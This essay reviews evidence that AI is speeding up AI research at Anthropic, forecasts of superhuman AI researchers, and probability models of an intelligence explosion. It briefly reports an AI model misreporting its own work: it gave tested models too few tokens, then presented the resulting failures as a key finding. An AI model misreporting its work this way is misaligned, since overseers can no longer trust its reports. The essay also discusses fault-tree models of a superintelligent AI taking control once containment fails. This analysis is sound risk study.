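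METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an alternative explanation for the speed-up. The other evidence in the public version is mainly interviews. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI. METR calls its own figure of about 80% a guess, with substantial uncertainty.

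The figure also applies only to the pace in October 2026. AI's contribution grew during the year, so its share of all the extra progress since October 2025 should be smaller.

If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the original, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). METR would also not be surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 or 3 times, for which the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1.

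Most of this contribution comes from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". The feedback loop at Anthropic is therefore partial, and people still choose the direction of the work.

### Code share and staff surveys

Anthropic published its assessment before METR did. In its August risk report, the company told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more.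 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for acceleration. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and wrote in an amended filing on 10 November that it had done so.

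The best-known company figure is the share of code that AI writes, which was over 80% at Anthropic by May 2026. It measures how much coding people have handed over to AI, but not how much faster research goes as a result. If programming took half of a researcher's time, then by Amdahl's law, automating all of it would at most double the researcher's speed. The share also cannot rise above 100%, so it could not track further gains once AI wrote all the code.

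The amount of code is no better as a measure. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered what Anthropic's code output implies about its researchers' speed. If the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster programming can raise useful output only up to a limit. Companies may increase their code output by much more than that, because code now takes little effort to write, and use the extra code to test ideas they would once have dropped as unpromising. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's model, so even people who study this full time have no agreed way to estimate progress from code output.

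Surveys come closer to measuring the right quantity, but people are poor judges of it. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October 2026. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026), a survey of AI use, cites METR's early-2025 study, in which people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

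Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded to Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. It asked Anthropic to define the gain precisely, say whether its leaders believed the number, and ideally let a third party do the interviews.

Direct measurement has the opposite bias. METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the software developers in its experiments had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiments therefore missed work where AI probably helps most, and their result is likely a lower bound. The true effect presumably lies somewhere in the wide range between the experimental result and the emoji.

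A lasting acceleration requires productivity to grow faster than before, so even a perfect measure of personal productivity would not measure acceleration. If AI made everyone four times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would speed up for a while, but diminishing returns would slow it towards its old rate. METR therefore pays more attention to changes in productivity growth than to the level of productivity.

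### Speeding up research, speeding it up more, and sustaining it

It is now hard to dispute that AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. The company, its staff and outside examiners with access to internal records all agree that it does, and faster growth in compute does not explain the change. The size of the speedup is uncertain, and it could be well below 1.7 if nostalgebraist is right.

The evidence that the speed-up is growing is weaker. METR thinks that AI mattered more in October 2026 than in late 2025, and staff report larger gains than they did earlier in the year. But METR's main analysis fits one straight line before October 2025 and a steeper one after it, which describes a pace that rose once and then held steady. If AI's contribution kept growing while the total pace stayed the same, other contributions must have shrunk. Alternatively, the pace may still have been rising, and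 a year of noisy scores is too short to show it. Scores from a few more models should help settle this.

Nobody has shown that the loop can sustain itself without growth in human labour or compute, and Anthropic was adding both throughout the period. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters for the near future, but a company without bottlenecks can still have returns too low to sustain the loop. Anthropic also redacted the details of the analysis.

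Six weeks earlier, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepted that AI was helping to improve AI, but estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He argued that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also saw no signs of acceleration.

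METR's findings count against that last observation, at least at Anthropic. They weaken the rest of Naam's argument less, because a company whose compute and staff are both growing can double its pace even with a loop that would fade if that growth stopped. If the loop is stronger than Naam estimated, the redacted data may show it. He had said that he could be wrong and that better data were needed, and METR's figures are the kind he was asking for.

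### Forecasts after the report

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version, drew a much bolder conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two:

1. AI capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
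2. Better algorithms need experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and there is no extra compute for experiments, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the required gain may be about ten times.

Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report. With a tenfold gain, each researcher would do ten days' work in a day. If they then produce better AI, which speeds them up further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

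The argument is useful because it shows how much would have to be true for the headline figure to be right, but it also magnifies any error in that figure. With the equal split in the first step, an overall acceleration of 1.3 requires a labour gain of only about 2.6 times, while an acceleration of 3 requires 25 times. METR would not be surprised by either acceleration, so the agreement with the staff polls is weak support. The extrapolation also assumes that the loop keeps strengthening, which is the claim with the least evidence.

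The AI Futures Project reacted almost as strongly. This forecasting group wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, about five months ahead of the scenario. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

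| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Recent gains in research taste (skill at choosing what to work on) continue in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The extra speed-up from each index point keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on automated tasks continue their trend | Late 2027 |
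| Staff's self-reported speed-up keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now think that this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Some of these methods do not depend on a self-sustaining loop. The straight-line forecast assumes the current pace continues, so a superhuman researcher could arrive in 2027 even if progress never accelerated again. In that respect, it is more robust than Cotra's forecast. But most of the rows draw on information from a single company, including the self-reports and code-like measures described above, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent estimates would be.

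The group's recent record is also a reason for caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's figure is too high, and they could not firmly conclude what had gone wrong with the model. When they also assumed that AI had sped up progress by only 1.2-fold in May, the model's forecast moved later again.

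Other forecasters changed their estimates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, though in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at real jobs as a result.

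The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. So even though everyone had seen the same public evidence, their forecasts for full automation still differed by more than a decade.

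### Research without an answer key

Much of that disagreement is about whether gains on benchmarks carry over to research. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a computer can usually check the answer, and the team was less sure that broader work had sped up equally. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, with few questions left that are hard enough to distinguish one model from the next. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difficulty with public models, whose research abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

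Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, thinks there is a more basic problem than measurement. Developers train models on problems with checkable answers, so we should expect the models to get better at them. Each automated loop replaces human judgement with a signal such as a test score, and somebody has to choose that signal and notice when it stops being useful. Salvaggio therefore asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Agents built from one model may also be too alike to supply the variety that new ideas need, and might end up repeating themselves.

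This is a good objection to the idea of a closed loop that runs without people, but it is weaker against what METR measured, because Anthropic's researchers still choose the signals. Salvaggio's most concrete evidence is a 2026 experiment in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could handle the engineering but failed at the research. They didn't respond to feedback or recognise when to abandon a failed approach and start again.

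Epoch AI found a milder version of the same pattern when it tried to hand its own work to AI. In October, it graded models against the standards it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average and did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

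In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

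A model that fails that standard can still be useful to a researcher. Someone who can spot a bad token budget in a minute may save days by letting the model write and run the experiment, which is the kind of help Anthropic's staff describe. The results are a bigger problem for forecasts of full automation, because nobody would be there to spot the mistake. But the gap may close quickly. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

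The November scores are also a reason to question METR's main measure. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which Anthropic's AECI is based on, yet Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch AI's own work. If two models with similar index scores can differ that much, a rise of 29 points a year could mean a larger or smaller gain in research ability than the index suggests.

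## What the paths share and where they differ

Anthropic's feedback loop runs through software, the only path with a measured speed-up. According to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. No other path has comparable evidence. The table lists Solomonoff and Moravec's speed explosion under chip technology because it also depends on better hardware.

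| Path | What improves | Time for one cycle | What must outrun diminishing returns | Likeliest limit | Evidence so far | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data, scaffolding | About 3 months for a main training run, less for post-training | Growth of the AI workforce on fixed hardware | Compute for experiments, tasks AI cannot do | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI | Ideas that work in small experiments keep failing in large training runs |
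| Chip technology | Performance of each chip | Many months, sometimes years | AI labour gained from better chips | Physical experiments at chipmakers | AI agents finish some designs but fail most test tasks | Design gets faster, but chip generations improve no faster |
| Chip production | Number of chips | Years | Output of robots, including more robots | Scarce machines, such as lithography machines | Chip sales double yearly, but with human labour | Robots are plentiful, but factories take as long to build as before |
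| Brain emulation | Cost, speed and number of emulated researchers | Unknown, since no human emulation exists | Labour gained from cheaper emulations | Inferring how neurons behave from a brain map | Complete maps of small animals' brains only | Complete maps of small brains keep failing to yield working models |
| Human enhancement | Inherited ability | At least 20 years | Each generation's skill at improving the next | Time to grow up and train | Predicted gain of about 6 IQ points from the best of ten embryos | The 20-year cycle already rules out years of progress in months |
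| Groups of AI agents and people | Rules and division of labour | Perhaps minutes if a computer can judge the result | Skill at improving the organization itself | Duplicated work, shared blind spots | Debate-like reasoning helps single models | Larger groups do no better, even with better coordination |

Davidson and colleagues think software, the fastest of their three loops, is the least likely to accelerate on its own. They give it a 50% chance, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. They expect a developer in a hurry to start with whatever brings results soonest, especially post-training, and to turn to chips as those gains run out. The three loops would then follow one another, and if one failed, its funding might move to the next.

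Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated the difference between digital and physical work. Agents in the model look for improvements by testing ideas. A more intelligent agent picks the best available idea more often, but its tests take just as long. An agent that always picked the best idea finished in 9.4 units of time when a test took one unit, and in 902 when a test took 100. Most of that gap comes from assuming that intelligence cannot shorten a test. An AI that designed better experiments or ran many at once would narrow it. Still, people on the chip and emulation paths have to wait for factories and microscopes.

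### How much several paths add

A long list of paths seems to make an explosion more likely, because every path would have to fail to prevent one. *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* quotes a draft by Muehlhauser that makes this argument and compares an explosion to the evolution of eyes, which can also happen in many ways.

The strength of the argument depends on how the paths are connected. Suppose, for illustration, that three paths each have a 20% chance of producing an explosion.

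- If the paths are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or about 51%. That leaves a 49% chance of an explosion.
- If all three need some condition that has a 40% chance of holding, and each then has a 50% chance, each path still has 20% overall. But the total is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5³), or 35%.
- If the paths stand or fall together, the total is 20%, the same as for one path.

| Illustrative case | Three paths | Six paths | Chance for a third path after two have failed |
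|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 49% | 74% | 20% |
| One shared condition | 35% | 39% | 7% |
| Stand or fall together | 20% | 20% | 0% |

If all the paths depend on a condition that has a 40% chance of holding, adding more paths cannot raise the total probability above 40%. Each failure also makes the remaining paths less likely to succeed, because it suggests that the condition does not hold. Whether chips could succeed where software has failed therefore depends on why software failed. A shortage of compute would not count against chips, but it would count against them if software failed because extra thinking had stopped producing results.

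Dependence can also raise the total. If each path could succeed only where the other two failed, the three chances would add up to 60%. A weak version of this is plausible if investors move money from a failed path to the next one. The illustration also leaves out the possibility that two loops, each too weak to accelerate alone, could accelerate together.

Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 90% chance that their three loops are strong enough in combination, which falls between two extremes. The chance that at least one loop is strong enough alone would be 96.5% if the loops were unrelated, and 80% if they depended on each other as closely as their individual probabilities allow. But the 90% estimate covers only acceleration after full automation, and production might accelerate too slowly to fit years of progress into months.

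### Fault trees and menus of scenarios

Safety engineers draw this kind of problem as a fault tree, a method that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces to the nuclear industry. The accident goes at the top, and the events that could lead to it are joined by gates below. An AND gate means all the events under it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. Analysts look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that would cause the accident.

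*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a tree of six conditions, all necessary for a catastrophe in which a superintelligent AI takes control from humanity. Three concern the AI's goals and whether anything could deter it. The other three are that self-improvement can lead to superintelligence, that someone builds a "seed AI" able to start the process, and that containment fails.

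The many paths are under the second of those, the seed AI, where OR gates join several ways to build one:

- an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence;
- a specialist that is good at AI research but below human level at most other things;
- an AI that copies part of the brain's design;
- a whole brain emulation;
- anything else, for which the tree has catch-all boxes.

Every cut set still includes the condition that self-improvement can lead to superintelligence. Adding more ways to build a seed AI would not remove that condition, so the tree resembles the 35% case rather than the 49% one. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of the values were too uncertain. They drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?" where they did not know whether one safety measure would be enough or several were needed.

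*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) instead builds scenarios from a set of options. Each scenario combines a source of AI capability, a way for the AI to gain autonomy, a number of AIs and a few other choices. The sources include a hardware overhang (an abundance of computers that a new AI could use immediately), a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion. Even without the choice of when an AI stops cooperating, there are 324 possible combinations, though many would make little sense.

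Sotala wanted to avoid relying on a single story with many specific details. That approach works well for catastrophe in general, but it offers less support for an intelligence explosion, because three of the four worked examples don't include one. In one of those three, companies and governments gradually hand decisions to AI because doing so is profitable.

Neither format shows how long a cycle takes or how strong a loop is. A gate is either open or shut, so a fault tree cannot represent two loops that are too weak separately but strong enough together. It also has trouble with one path reviving another. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) gives the example of an AI that gains power gradually and later finds a way to become far more powerful. An analyst can also easily leave out shared causes, such as a financial crash that could stop several paths at once, and the tree's overall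 probability will then be too high.

### The conditions behind the paths

All the paths need good returns to intelligence, meaning that more or better thinking must keep producing improvements as the problems get harder. In Luuk's model, these returns depend on how many of the available ideas would work. One agent always picks the best idea, while another does so a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. If half of the ideas would work, the better agent is only 1.8 times as fast, because random picks often succeed. If one in a hundred would work, it is about nine times as fast. It can never be more than ten times as fast, but that limit depends on a narrow definition of intelligence, in which both agents choose from the same pool of ideas.

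The returns could thus be high in software and low in chip design, or the reverse, so the paths only partly share this condition. The research paths all depend on how far thinking can replace experiments. Progress in software, chip technology and emulation would slow down if a thousand times as many researchers still had to wait for the same few tests.

Most of the paths also need AI that can do nearly all of the work. Better chips mostly supply more AI labour, so the same unautomated tasks that limit software in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* would limit them too. Brain emulation depends least on such AI, since an emulated person could do any research the original could, but it is far from ready.

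Continued investment matters to all the paths, though not equally. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are spending more, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. If the money ran out, chip factories would probably be affected first, while software research could continue for a while on existing chips.

A deliberate halt would also affect the paths unevenly. Sotala argues that blocking one route to dangerous AI is not enough, because any of the others could still lead to it. Barrett and Baum suggest that review boards might work better against brain-inspired AI, which could need a large dedicated project, than against an AI that emerges from networks people already rely on. So the absence of a halt is a condition all the paths share only if the halt would cover all of them.

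### One detailed story

People can also overestimate the chance of an explosion by looking at a single path in too much detail. *Burdensome Details* describes a 1981 experiment in which 68% of the subjects thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. But two things can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all.

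People can make the same error with forecasts about AI. In one possible story, a company automates its research, discovers a much better training method, keeps it secret, uses its AI to design new chips and leaves every rival behind. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 33% chance. Many readers will still find it more convincing than the claim that a company will automate its research. A detailed story can be a good reason to think an explosion more likely if it shows readers a route they had overlooked, but the story can never be more likely than the explosion it describes.

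Sceptics can make a similar mistake in reverse, because dividing a claim into more parts makes it look less likely without changing its probability. *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* argues that a precise definition of explosive self-improvement would reveal many requirements, all of which must hold. If ten requirements are independent and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all ten hold is only 35%. But if each has a 99% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all ten hold is 90%.

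The structure of a model can therefore raise or lower its estimate. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI catastrophe, in which several conditions must all hold, with Nate Soares's, in which any one of several is enough. The probability of the outcome can't be higher than that of the least likely condition in the first kind of model, or lower than that of the most likely condition in the second. The article adds that real disasters usually combine the two, and an intelligence explosion would too.

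### Which uncertainty matters more

In the illustrative case with a shared condition, adding three paths raises the total from 35% to 39%, and so does raising each path's own chance from 50% to 75%. Raising the chance of the shared condition from 40% to 60% brings the total to about 53%. The paths' own chances would matter more than the condition's if the shared condition were nearly certain and the paths were weak. If the condition had a 90% chance and each path had a 10% chance once it was met, the total would be 24%, and doubling each path's chance would raise it to 44%.

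The first case is probably closer to the truth. Davidson and colleagues expect some combination of loops to accelerate once AI can do all the work, so their main uncertainties are whether AI will get that far and whether regulation or war will intervene. Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts about returns to intelligence would reject their 90% estimate, but that disagreement is also about a condition the paths share.

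An explosion in the next few years is a partial exception, because it would almost have to come from software. New chips take too long, and emulation is not ready. Its chances would depend heavily on whether AI researchers can make progress without more compute for experiments. But this too is largely a question of how far thinking can replace experiments. The bigger uncertainty about whether an explosion will happen therefore seems to be how strong the shared conditions are, especially the returns to intelligence. The path matters more for how fast the explosion would be and how much warning people would get.

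## Whether an unknown mechanism is a reason to reject the hypothesis

In October 2013, two mathematicians in Sweden argued about whether there was yet anything to believe or disbelieve about an intelligence explosion. One of them had a blog, and its readers had complained that he gave futurist scenarios too much credit, so he invited his sceptical colleague to write a guest post. The post, *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (Sumpter, 2013), used a story to make the sceptical case.

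Someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago sees the first wheeled chariot and imagines vehicles without horses, tracks across the planet, and flying machines with bombs that can destroy a city. The neighbours call this nonsense and tell the dreamer to get on with the harvest. The dreamer then makes real progress by building a four-wheeled wagon to carry the crops.

Sumpter deliberately made the dreamer right about the future, but he argued that the neighbours were right too, because one passing chariot is hardly any evidence about bombers. He used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to explain this. Given the chariot, wagons were so much more probable than bombers that the neighbours could call the bombers nonsense. By "nonsense" he meant a claim with too little basis in observation. He added that he did not know whether the intelligence explosion hypothesis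 was true.

The story supports the sound rule that we should judge a belief by the evidence its holder had, not by how things turned out. The comparison of probabilities is less useful. The world can have both wagons and bombers, so they are not rival explanations of the chariot, and a high probability for one does not make the other less likely.

### Climate forecasts and a half marathon

Häggström (2013), the blog's owner, replied the next day in *No nonsense*. He found two separate claims in the guest post, that an intelligence explosion is not a scientific topic and that it is very unlikely to happen. He called himself agnostic about whether it would happen and only tried to show that Sumpter's argument failed.

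Häggström answered the first claim by comparing the subject with climate science. Nobody in 2013 could directly test the hypothesis that an intelligence explosion would probably happen around 2100, but nobody can directly test a long-range climate forecast either. Scientists accept such forecasts because they follow from things that can be tested, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. He thought that work on an intelligence explosion also had data to start from, including the growth of computing power and the fact that nature had produced intelligent life at least once. He granted that climate science had an incomparably firmer basis.

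Häggström is right that the topic can be scientific, because a distant date does not put a question outside science. Sumpter accepted much of this, replying that the two fields lay on a spectrum and that "nonsense" was his word for one end of it. He also had a good answer to the comparison with climate science, which he said had developed because it had more data, not because people had thought harder. Climate scientists can measure most of the quantities their forecasts depend on, but in 2013 nobody had a comparable measurement of the returns to AI research.

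On the second claim, Häggström objected that Sumpter had inferred a low probability from difficulty. An intelligence explosion is far harder to achieve than a robot that can stay upright in a gust of wind, but it does not follow that it is far less probable. His counterexample was a half marathon he had entered and finished 16 times. Running all 21 kilometres is much harder than running the first 500 metres, yet he put his chance of completing the full distance at about 0.97, compared with about 0.995 for the first 500 metres.

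A commenter thought the example weak, because the race is more or less the first 500 metres run 42 times, and offered a better one. In 1919, someone could have concluded that a flight to the Moon was extremely unlikely because the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard was struggling to make a rocket fly straight for ten metres. Technology accumulates, so the difficulty of today's step is a poor guide to what people will manage in fifty years. The commenter added that nobody in 1919 could have known whether a Moon landing was likely.

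Häggström is right about the logic. But Sumpter answered that he had never meant to call an explosion unlikely, only to deny that discussing it made sense with the data available. His post had suggested otherwise by calling the probability of the bombers "very low", but his new position was stronger. He could predict Häggström's race because he had a model of how people run, tested on Häggström and many others. He could make similar, less precise predictions about walking robots. For an intelligence explosion he could think of many possible models, based on bioengineering, hardware trends or the programs that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but he could not estimate their parameters. Only some of them predicted an explosion. He did not know where the decisive step would come from, and "nobody else appears to either".

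Sumpter was right on this point, at least as of 2013. Häggström's 0.97 was credible because of sixteen finished races, and an intelligence explosion had no such record. Häggström did not really dispute this. He called the probability a deep and difficult problem and accepted that existing research on it was very poor compared with established sciences. But he didn't think this was a reason to give up, and he told Sumpter that one person's failure to find a promising approach did not mean that nobody else could.

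### "Not established" and "not worth taking seriously"

Another commenter, Emil, argued that exponential trends in population and life expectancy run into physical limits, that computing would too, and that nobody had shown an explosion was even possible. Häggström answered that it is a huge jump from "X has not been established" to "there is no reason to take the possibility of X seriously", and that a lot of evidence falls in between. Emil replied that there was no reason to think an explosion possible in the first place. This is a different argument from saying that nobody has proved it, and it needs its own support. Physical limits supply only part of that support, because growth that must eventually stop need not stop early.

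The two mathematicians did not reach agreement. Charles Darwin spent years collecting observations before he sketched a theory, and Sumpter suggested comparing how much of *On the Origin of Species* is data with how much of a typical text on the intelligence explosion is. Häggström suspected that they simply disagreed about how much deduction science can tolerate for each unit of observation, and said he would tolerate more when the question was so important. A question's importance is a good reason to study it but doesn't make any particular answer more probable, so Sumpter's stricter standard is better for deciding what to believe.

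That standard gives a different result in 2026. Sumpter could not say which field the step would come from, but AI companies are now automating their own software research, and outsiders have measured a partial feedback loop in one of them. People can therefore name a path and test parts of a model against data, as Sumpter asked, though they still cannot say whether the gains will outweigh diminishing returns. His objection is now a much weaker argument that there is nothing to study, but it has lost much less force against anyone who offers a confident probability.

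A forum post from the same period, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, similarly complains that most arguments for recursive self-improvement appeal only because they are vague. It compares intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light helps only if its reach grows by more than the distance to the next discovery, and we "simply don't know" whether it does. That is a reason to suspend judgement. But the post also doubts that the evidence justifies a probability clearly above 1%, and this uncertainty can't justify so low a figure by itself. The post also asks why no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. This had looked like a sign of some deep obstacle, but DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess that way in 2017, only a few years later.

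### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad demands extraordinary evidence for an intelligence explosion, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects one. Showing that very fast growth is physically possible, or that the evidence doesn't rule it out, is not enough for him.

He defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, meaning the probability it deserves before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. On this definition, the principle that such a claim needs strong evidence to become credible follows from Bayes' theorem. A claim that starts at 1% reaches even odds only with evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the claim starts at 20%, a ratio of 4 is enough.

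The principle therefore supports giving the hypothesis a low probability, but not rejecting it. Thorstad mostly claims no more than this. He asks for "low credence" until the burden of proof is met, and says that his reasons for doubt do not make an explosion physically impossible. In one passage he goes further and writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", though he adds that others may disagree. The burden of proof doesn't justify that stronger claim. His growth objections would have to be close to decisive to justify it, and they are serious but not that strong.

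How much evidence the hypothesis needs also depends on how large an explosion it claims. Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will continue until machines surpass people by about as much as people surpass mice. He has a good reason to give that claim a low initial probability, because fast growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model of 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. But a briefer period of growth could stop far short of what Thorstad disputes and still count as an intelligence explosion. Someone could consistently give the stronger claim a probability of 1% and the weaker one 20%.

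### How much a missing mechanism should lower belief

Bayes' theorem can also show what a missing mechanism is worth as evidence. Call the hypothesis H. Let a be the chance that the mechanism would still be missing if H were true, and b the chance that it would be missing if H were false. Then

P(H, given that the mechanism is missing) = P(H) × a / [P(H) × a + (1 − P(H)) × b].

Suppose that someone starts at 20%. In a young field, researchers would probably not have worked out the mechanism yet even if H were true, so a might be 0.8. If H is false there is no real mechanism to find, but people sometimes convince themselves of one anyway, so b might be 0.95 instead of 1. The result is

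0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.16 / 0.92 ≈ 17%.

Now suppose that capable people have searched for a long time, with good instruments, in the places where the mechanism ought to be. If H were true, they would probably have found it, so a falls to 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%. These numbers are illustrative, and the table shows the results for other starting points.

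| Starting probability | Mechanism missing in a young field | Mechanism missing after a thorough search | Mechanism found by a thorough search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 20% | 17% | 5% | 80% |
| 50% | 46% | 17% | 94% |

A missing mechanism is always some evidence against the hypothesis here, because a is smaller than b. The strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on how likely the search was to succeed. The last column follows from the same assumptions. If failing to find a mechanism in a thorough search is strong evidence against the hypothesis, finding one must be evidence for it. A sceptic whose view wouldn't change if a mechanism were found can't consistently count the failure to find one against the hypothesis.

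It is easy to count the missing mechanism twice. Someone who has already gone from 20% to 17% because the mechanism is missing should apply the second calculation to the original 20%, since the thorough search replaces the earlier, weaker evidence. Similarly, a sceptic whose starting probability is low because nobody can explain how an explosion would happen should not lower it again for the same reason.

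The software path mainly lacks a demonstration that progress would accelerate without more people or compute. The search has not been thorough, since the most useful experiments are still proposals and Anthropic's best evidence is redacted. Even if the loop were strong enough, outsiders might well not know it yet. So a is probably closer to 0.8 than to 0.2, and the lack of a public demonstration should lower belief only a little. It should lower belief more if the companies run the experiments and publish results that show no acceleration.

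### Continental drift

People often cite continental drift as a warning against demanding a mechanism. In the usual version, geologists rejected the theory Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 because he could not explain what moved the continents, then accepted in the 1960s that he was right. The historian Naomi Oreskes (1999) disputes this explanation in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, concluding that American geologists rejected drift because it seemed to conflict with the basic standards of their discipline.

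A shorter account by Oreskes, *Continental Drift*, describes a lively debate about mechanisms in the 1920s. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slid downhill over a glassy layer. John Joly thought heat from radioactive elements melted the layer underneath from time to time. Arthur Holmes argued that the same heat drove convection currents in the mantle, which dragged the continents along. This is close to the modern explanation. Many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause, but this did not weaken the opposition in America. Wegener's critics there disliked that he seemed to have started with the theory and looked for evidence afterwards. The theory also conflicted with a model of the Earth's crust that had worked very well for them, and with their habit of using the present to interpret the past.

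Other scholars disagree. The philosophers Weber and Šešelja, quoted in Pellegrini's *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (2022), hold that accepted physics gave scientists a positive reason to oppose Wegener. (Pellegrini thinks that social and cultural factors explain the outcome better than either side's logic.) Wegener had proposed that tidal forces and forces from the Earth's rotation moved the continents, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys easily showed that these were far too weak. If that is why geologists rejected continental drift, they did so because a proposed mechanism had been refuted, not because the mechanism was unknown.

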